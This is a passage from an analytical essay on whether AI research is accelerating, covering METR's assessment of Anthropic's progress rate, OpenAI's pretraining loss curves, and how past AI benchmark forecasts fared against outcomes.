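| Months since Opus 4.6 | Slope ratio after a step of 5.8 points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 1.2 |

The ratio of 4.28 was therefore a poor forecast, even if it accurately described those two months.

Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 points above the old line, which is less than a month early and within the usual scatter. It didn't set a record, so it doesn't enter the slope ratio, but it is evidence that whatever lifted Mythos Preview had not lifted the rest of Anthropic's models by the same amount. One plausible cause is size, because leaked information described a new tier of models larger than Opus. Moving to a larger tier would produce a one-off gain unless the company kept moving to larger ones. Anthropic credited human research and gave no details.

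We can't judge from Opus 4.7 whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research. Anthropic's staff had probably used Mythos Preview for a while before the announcement, but there was little time for that to affect a model released nine days afterwards. Anthropic may also have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's outputs. If so, Opus 4.7 might have been below the trend without them.

### Anthropic's trend and the industry's

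Outside analysts called Mythos Preview roughly on trend for the industry as a whole. That is compatible with the model being five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend, because a company that is behind can jump a long way just by catching up. For example, if the industry's trend predicts a score of 160 and a company's own trend predicts 155, a model from that company that scores 161 is 6 points above the company's trend and 1 point above the industry's.

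In April 2026, the industry frontier was close to its own trend. Epoch AI gives a score of 136.6 to o1-mini, the September 2024 model that began its series of record-setting reasoning models. At 14 points a year, the frontier should have reached about 159 by late April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 that month, which put it about two months ahead of the trend.

That 161.3 isn't comparable to the 161 on Anthropic's chart, which uses the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that Anthropic can estimate a model's score from any subset of its internal and external benchmarks. Anthropic may also have trained its models with its internal tests more in mind. The analyst Ramez Naam tried to convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale with Claude's help and got a less impressive result for Mythos Preview, but at least one older score on his chart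 didn't match the public figure.

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from Benjamin Todd's newsletter, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first quarter of 2026. Some of that growth could have come from taking market share from OpenAI. Once Anthropic has most of the industry's revenue, it can't grow much this way, so its growth will then be better evidence about AI as a whole.

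The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview performed well above trend on cyber tasks. A jump like this may not show up in a general index. Someone defending computer networks should give much more weight to the institute's result than to the industry-wide index, and someone forecasting general progress should do the reverse.

All four findings can therefore be true together. Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's earlier models, roughly on the industry's trend, and unusually good at cyber tasks, while Opus 4.7 stayed on the old trend line.

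### METR's investigation of Anthropic

By November, scores from later models were available. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after working with the company's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

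Mythos Preview can't account for all of this, because a model that is five months early gives a slope ratio of only 1.4 over 12 months, just below the bottom of METR's interval. Much of the remaining evidence comes from three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Mowshowitz says the recent internal models raised the estimated ratio to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in a system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models.

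METR's new rate of about 29 points a year almost exactly matches the 28.8 that Anthropic calculated in April with a break at Opus 4.5. If the 67.4 points a year from the other breakpoint had continued, the AECI would have risen by about 34 points between April and October, instead of the 14 or 15 that METR's line implies. The estimate that used more releases after the break was far more accurate, although this isn't a fully independent test because METR's line includes some of the same scores.

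Adding unreleased models mainly at the recent end of a chart also makes progress look faster, because companies have presumably had better models internally than publicly for years. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, points out that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. An extra 1.65 points at the end of a one-year period would raise the ratio by about 0.1, or half the difference between 1.7 and 1.9. METR's data did include one unreleased model from 2022, but one old model can't fully correct for this bias.

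The 95% interval also understates the uncertainty. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Drawing also on evidence it couldn't publish, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

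All these figures are for well-specified tasks. Naam finds a growing gap between benchmarks and practice on messier work. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's real research grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He used little data from Anthropic because the company had published less, so his result can't show that METR was wrong about Anthropic. But it is a good reason not to assume that when progress on benchmarks doubles, progress on everything else does too.

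### What Anthropic redacted

METR had access to more information than it could publish, including scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and data on Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share even with METR.

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including a detailed description of the data and the analysis of bottlenecks (shortages of computing power, data or new ideas that could slow progress). METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

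Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

Outsiders can use the public AECI chart to test whether progress sped up, but the redactions keep them from testing METR's explanation of why. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, the estimate implies that AI assistance contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and that without AI assistance progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR's reasons for this estimate are mostly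 secret, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

METR has some independence. NDTV reports that it relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its researchers disagreed among themselves about parts of the result. These facts make it easier to believe that METR wasn't simply repeating Anthropic's view, but they don't replace evidence that others can check.

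### A threshold near two

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic has set a safety threshold at a doubling of its rate of progress. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, calls such a doubling "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI has to be a plausible cause of the doubling.

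*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the company below the threshold, but that the private version was less confident. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a ratio of 1.97.

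METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the investigation, thinks Anthropic had crossed the dramatic-acceleration threshold by November. In the filing for its stock-market launch, Anthropic said more cautiously that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

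The data are too imprecise to distinguish an AECI ratio of 1.97 from one of 2. The ratio's 95% interval is 1.3 wide, and choosing different baseline years could move the estimate by more than 0.03. A company that wants to act before it crosses a threshold of 2 should start when the interval first includes 2, rather than wait for the central estimate to pass it.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

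Cotra reasons that if AI really has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two.

AI capability depends on the amount of computing power used for training multiplied by how efficiently the company's algorithms use it, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose each normally contributes 1 unit of growth a year, for a total of 2. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must contribute 3 units to double the total to 4, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms already provided two-thirds of the growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3, because AI may not be responsible for the whole speed-up.

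Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so their labour is only one input to better algorithms. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power for experiments, doubling the rate of progress takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner and Anthropic has already had several months of faster progress.

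Anthropic's staff gave similar numbers. Those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But these figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls. In a similar poll about Mythos Preview in April, 130 volunteers chose from a fixed list of answers. Anthropic warned that quick reactions to such a question might not be reliable. The agreement between 10 and 12 could easily be a coincidence.

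The model's assumptions matter just as much. In April Anthropic said that its researchers would need a speed-up of about 40 times to double its overall progress. Ryan Greenblatt disagreed and estimated that a speed-up of 4 times would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast. Cotra's formula uses a square root, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. Anthropic's figure of 40 would imply an exponent of only 0.25 to 0.3, if the rest of her model is right. With that exponent, a 12-fold speed-up would make algorithms improve about twice as fast and overall progress about 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast. The survey results therefore fit a doubling under Cotra's assumptions but suggest a smaller effect under Anthropic's.

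### A late arrival from 2024

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts the explanation. As the last section described, the whole industry's frontier started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI also reports that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist looks at each company's frontier models separately and finds that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, even on the public ECI. Each company seems to have doubled its rate once, at a different time. Perhaps Anthropic began to benefit fully from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

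On this reading, progress at Anthropic could double without the industry's rate doubling again. Epoch AI still describes the public frontier's growth since September 2024 as a straight line of 14 points a year. If AI assistance had given every leading company a second doubling in late 2025, that rate should have risen to about 28. METR's lower ratio of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, also fits this reading. The public frontier leaves out unreleased models, though, so it might not show a very recent acceleration yet.

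METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, because it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why progress stayed fast in 2026. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which rules out the simplest explanation other than AI. A company could still have learned to use the same compute better, for instance by moving more of it into reinforcement learning. METR had data on reinforcement learning and may have ruled this out too, but its reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

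### Or a step and a smaller slope change

dprkay suggests another reading after redrawing METR's chart in several ways with Claude. In this version, Mythos caused a substantial step, and progress then continued at 1.63 times the rate from before Mythos. dprkay agrees that METR's data rules out a step alone. The combined version fits well, but it has an extra quantity to adjust, leaves out the Sonnet models, and relies on only a few scores after the break. A good fit under those conditions isn't strong evidence.

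The table shows what each reading implies about Anthropic's AECI. It assumes an old rate of 15.3 points a year, which is METR's 29 divided by 1.9, and puts Mythos halfway through the first year.

| Reading | Gain, October 2025 to October 2026 | Gain in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15 | 15 |
| Mythos step only | 21 | 15 |
| Mythos step, then 1.63 times the old rate | 26 | 25 |
| Late arrival of OpenAI's 2024 gains | 29 | 29 |
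| AI assistance that keeps growing | 29 | more than 29 |

Only the first two rows are clearly inconsistent with METR's interval, which corresponds to gains of about 23 to 43 points in the first year. The gain in the next year should help distinguish between the last two rows, as long as Anthropic doesn't deliberately slow down. A gain of 29 points would fit a one-off improvement in training methods, but a gain of 45 would be hard to explain that way.

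Other companies may provide an earlier test. If AI assistance caused the acceleration, companies with similarly capable AI should speed up too, even if they had already adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. If Anthropic was only catching up, OpenAI should not accelerate a second time. The pace of OpenAI's released models so far favours nostalgebraist's view, but its unreleased models would be a better test.

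### Who expected a doubling

McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised either, and noted that Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card. He also cited Todd, who had extended Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads and reached a similar view of how fast AI was taking over the work.

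The people who were surprised, including METR's own team, had expected much less. Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 is entirely below METR's interval, although its upper end is the 1.3 that METR said it would not find surprising.

Cotra called the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She thought it pointed to much faster progress than most outside researchers had predicted, including the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Mowshowitz estimated that the acceleration was several months ahead of that scenario.

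How strongly people react depends on how they explain the ratio as well as on its size. Someone who agrees with nostalgebraist's reading can accept the ratio of 1.9 and still expect Anthropic's progress to continue at its new rate. Cotra expects faster AI to speed up the next round of research, so she predicts a much larger ratio next year based on the same 1.9.

### OpenAI's loss curve bends

Two weeks after METR's report, a different measure showed an even bigger acceleration. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The series runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, with a further internal model (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

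OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a recent model that produced new mathematical results scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the corresponding perplexities are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the data, excluding the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

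But the old rate was unusually slow. GPT-3.5 came out in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, at most 15 months apart. The loss fell by about 0.08 in that time, or at least 0.064 a year. A rate of 0.156 a year is at most about 2.4 times as fast.

If the loss had kept falling from GPT-4's 0.91 at the earlier pace of 0.064 a year, it would have reached about 0.69 by autumn 2026. The actual figure is still higher, at 0.76. AI Impacts wouldn't count the drop to 0.76 as a discontinuity, because it excludes progress that only catches up with an earlier trend.

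A trend based on two models is weak, though, and both scores are rounded. Loss also tends to get harder to reduce as it falls, so there was no good reason to expect GPT-4's rate of improvement to last three more years. The 7.1 therefore probably overstates how unusual 2026 was, and the 2.4 may understate it.

### Delayed work, AI assistance or a faulty test

OpenAI says the acceleration came mostly from long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a smaller extent from automation. It also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

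The LessWrong user gw (2026) develops the first part of that explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Then, in about March 2026, very close to the bend in METR's chart, it produced a model codenamed Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use the computing power it had built up in the meantime for one or more larger training runs. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months, so there was enough time for such a run.

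A backlog of unused improvements could be big enough to explain the fall in loss, even if research didn't speed up. Suppose OpenAI's researchers found improvements that would lower the loss by 0.05 a year, but couldn't use them for two years. Once they could, the backlog alone would lower the loss by 0.10. METR's steeper line implies a fall of about 0.09 in the seven months from February to September.

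gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis. The criticism is reasonable, because OpenAI's own account supports the same general explanation. It doesn't exclude AI assistance, which may have become more important in the latest models. If the backlog was the main cause, the fall should slow down once OpenAI has used it up. OpenAI expects further new capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the rate of 2026, but more than a year at 0.05 a year.

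The measurement could also be partly wrong. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz discusses a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a passage into 100 tokens, and a model's total loss on it is 91, or 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 90 tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well will have a loss of 1.01 per token.

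An uncorrected tokenizer change would hide some of the progress made around 2024, making the early line too flat and the ratio of 7.1 too high. It wouldn't explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again then.

The researcher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out text set is small. A small set makes each score less precise, but every model is tested on the same text, so random error is unlikely to produce a steady fall across several models. A bias is a more likely cause of such a fall. Loss on code can fall faster than loss on other text if later models train on more code. OpenAI says that GPT-2 and GPT-3 can't be fairly judged on code for this reason. Results for the same 13 models on ordinary prose would show how much the choice of text matters.

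Even if the curve is accurate, loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that capabilities improve seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-5.2 performed much better mainly because of reasoning and other training after pretraining. Raschka is right that pretraining can still produce gains, but for almost three years most of OpenAI's progress came from later training. The industry's ECI trend also didn't accelerate anywhere near sevenfold in 2026.

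### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows it next to OpenAI's, and the loss falls over time in both. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also sees three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit on AI development, as OpenAI had proposed.

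The levels of the two curves aren't comparable, because the companies use different text and tokenizers. The dates when the curves bend are more informative, because they aren't affected by the tokenizer or the difficulty of the text as long as each company keeps both the same over time.

A falling loss fits every explanation, so the timing of any bend matters more than the fall itself.

| Explanation | What Anthropic's loss curve should show |
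|---|---|
| OpenAI had a backlog of its own | No bend at Anthropic in early 2026 |
| A fault in OpenAI's test | No bend at Anthropic in early 2026 |
| AI assistance with pretraining at both companies | A steeper fall that continues through 2026 |
| Mythos was mainly a larger model | A step down at Mythos, then the old rate |
| Anthropic caught up in reinforcement learning | No bend in late 2025, although the AECI rose faster |

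The last row follows because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and doesn't affect this loss. If the AECI sped up in late 2025 while the loss kept falling at its old rate, the extra progress must have come after pretraining. That would support nostalgebraist's reading, although AI could also have helped improve the later stage.

The comparison would be easier if Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models on the same new text and reported the loss per character, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. They would also need to report how much compute they used for each model. If the loss fell faster only because training runs grew faster, models trained with a fixed amount of compute should have improved at the old rate, but they should have improved faster if AI was finding better algorithms.

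## Checking your sense of surprise against recorded forecasts

METR's estimate for Anthropic shocked some readers, while others said they had expected it. You can test such claims only against a forecast that was made before the result and includes probabilities.

### Turning surprise into a number

Before a result comes out, the forecaster writes down at least three scores: a 10th percentile (a score that the result has a 10% chance of falling below), a 50th and a 90th. When the result arrives, they find its percentile in their forecast. In the first section's example, two people forecast 18 and the actual score was 24. That is the 88th percentile for the person whose standard deviation was 5 points, and above the 99.9999th for the person whose standard deviation was 1 point.

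Surprisal expresses the same thing in bits:

surprisal = −log₂(p)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave the event. An event with a 50% chance, such as a coin landing heads, has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A 10% chance gives 3.3 bits and a 1% chance gives 6.6. The score of 24 had a surprisal of about 3 bits under one forecaster's prediction and 30 under the other's.

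For a numerical result, p should be the probability of a score at least that high, because any exact score is improbable. If a forecaster thought every whole number from 1 to 100 was equally likely, using the probability of the exact score would give 6.6 bits of surprise for every result. A forecaster who would have been just as surprised by a very low score should double p, which lowers the surprise by one bit.

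Surprisals of independent events add up. The difference between two people's surprisals at an event measures how strongly it supports one person's forecast over the other's. If one gave the event a 20% chance and the other 5%, the difference is 2 bits, so the event supports the first forecast over the second by a factor of four.

### Four surprises out of ten

A calibrated forecaster sees one result in ten land above the 90th percentile, so a single one there is no sign of a mistake. Four out of ten would be. If the results are independent, the chance of four or more is

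Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 4 to 10,

which is about 1.3%, or 6.3 bits. The forecaster should conclude that the 90th percentiles were too low. The opposite mistake is much harder to detect, because a calibrated forecaster has a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten above the 90th percentile.

As in the search for jumps across many benchmarks, surprises are weaker evidence when results move together. If the ten benchmarks form five pairs, and both members of a pair always land on the same side of the 90th percentile, the chance of four or more surprises is 8%. It is 19% with two groups of five, and 10% if all ten move together, the same as the chance of a surprise on any one benchmark.

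### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

The best-known example of AI forecasters being badly surprised comes from Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group created MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. In August 2021 he commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through Hypermind, which pays professional forecasters for accuracy. His *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their first set of predictions with the highest scores achieved by 30 June 2022.

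| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (robustness of image recognition) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters had expected just over 50% on MATH in 2025, so the result came three years early. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast aggressive, because the record was 6.9% when they made it.

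Part of the error came from the software, because Hypermind limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH performance in 2026 without that limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

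The forecast's error also depended heavily on the question's closing date. The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva model, whose results appeared the day the question closed. Until then the record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

The forecasters expected the MATH score to rise by 0.7 in log-odds, and it rose by 2.6, or 3.9 times as much. In Erdil and Sevilla's model of benchmark records, about one improvement in eleven is at least 3.9 times the median. A forecaster with the same central guess but the model's wider spread would have put Minerva's result near the 91st percentile. This comparison treats the whole year's gain as one improvement and uses a model that came out after the contest, but it suggests that the forecasters' narrow spread was a bigger mistake than their low central guess.

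A year later, Steinhardt scored his own July 2022 forecasts. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) puts the next MATH result, 69.6%, at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, surprisals of 0.8 and 1.6 bits. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their July 2022 median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

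Two results can't establish that anyone is calibrated, so Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecasts. He had correctly expected much of the gain on MMLU to come from larger models. On MATH, he had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data, and that the next model to set a record might have less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. Some of his errors cancelled out, which he couldn't have learned from the percentile alone.

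### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent track records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that came true. The surprisals are calculated from those probabilities. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long texts.

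| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% (2.2 bits) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) |
| MMLU score | 25% (2.0 bits) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% (1.2 bits) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% (3.5 bits) | 2.3% (5.4 bits) |

The superforecasters' surprisals add up to 15 bits and the experts' to 9. If the four outcomes were independent, the 6-bit difference would favour the experts by a factor of about 64. But better language models raised all four, so the true factor is much smaller.

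Some superforecasters may have based their forecasts on an outdated score. In the tournament's first round, their 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% around the time they answered. Steinhardt thinks they had missed that result. They later raised their forecasts.

Although the experts did better on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 of 172 questions that the institute could score by 2025. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either. The institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favors simple rules.

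The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it was.

Accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so such scores give little help in deciding whose predictions about AI catastrophe to believe. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, in which participants had incentives to share their best arguments, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

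### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021, Christiano, who expects mostly smooth progress, and Yudkowsky, who expects breaks in trend, found one clear numerical disagreement. It was over whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, while Christiano first gave it less than 4%.

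Christiano then looked through ten years of Olympiad papers and imagined how a very impressive automated theorem prover would do. He judged that it probably couldn't win gold in four of those years, might just manage it in four, and had a real chance in two. Gold looked much easier to win than he had expected, partly because solving four of the six problems was enough in some years. He raised his forecast to 8%, and gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025.

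AI systems reached gold standard in July 2025, though they all failed on problem 6, usually the hardest. The result had a surprisal of at most 2.6 bits under Yudkowsky's forecast and 3.6 bits under Christiano's, so it favours Yudkowsky's by a factor of at least two. If Christiano had kept his first answer, the factor would have been more than four.

A factor of two is a modest win. Both men thought the event would probably not happen, and Christiano did better than the tournament's superforecasters, who gave a lower probability a year later. Christiano had said at the time that IMO gold was a noisy test, because the exam's difficulty varies so much from year to year. Harder problems could have delayed the medal even with the same technology.

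By January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad. Several systems got perfect scores in July, so her surprisal at AI solving that problem was only 0.3 bits.

### Five problems out of fifteen

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, superforecasters and others through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, roughly five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

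The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But one reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four previous leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI had already solved.

A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem, independently, has about a 5% chance of solving five or more out of 15. If four such models take the test and only the best score counts, the chance rises to about 18%, or 2.5 bits of surprise. The experts may well have been too pessimistic, but a record score on 15 problems needs a much wider interval than one on 500. The medians also don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

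The panel repeats some questions, so its results can also show how people revise their views. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey wave in which panelists answered a question from summer 2025 again and gave near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon.

Another forecast will take until 2029 to check. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. This meant that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%, so a tripling would favour the experts' forecast by a factor of 2.5, while no tripling would favour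 the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.15.

### A year when the medians were close

Forecasters did much better on benchmarks in 2025. AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Many were early in their careers in AI and expected human-level AI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

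| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result, which is almost exactly what calibration requires. But the intervals covered only five results, so if one unexpected model had raised all five scores, most of the forecasters would have looked overconfident. Giving intervals was also optional, and the people who did may have been better at setting them.

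While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. Forecasters overreacted slightly. Their median forecast for the end of the year went from about 30% too low before the announcement to about 10% too high afterwards. Epoch AI's author made a bigger mistake of the same kind in May, when he expected a score clearly above 50%.

The forecasters did worse on revenue, expecting a combined annualised total of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the actual figure. The survey had given them a starting value of $4.7 billion, based partly on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting value would have given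 $19.2 billion, so the outdated value explains only a small part of the error.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent, erred in the other direction. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

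The 65% depends on how the graders average. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The graders prefer to average by category because they consider computing power a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do.

One of the grades depends on whether progress is compared with the group's model or with the graph it published, which contained a mistake. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central version of the model, but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph. A time horizon that is on schedule for METR's tasks may also be far behind on real work. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the scenario's task lengths are more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google report from their own use of AI.

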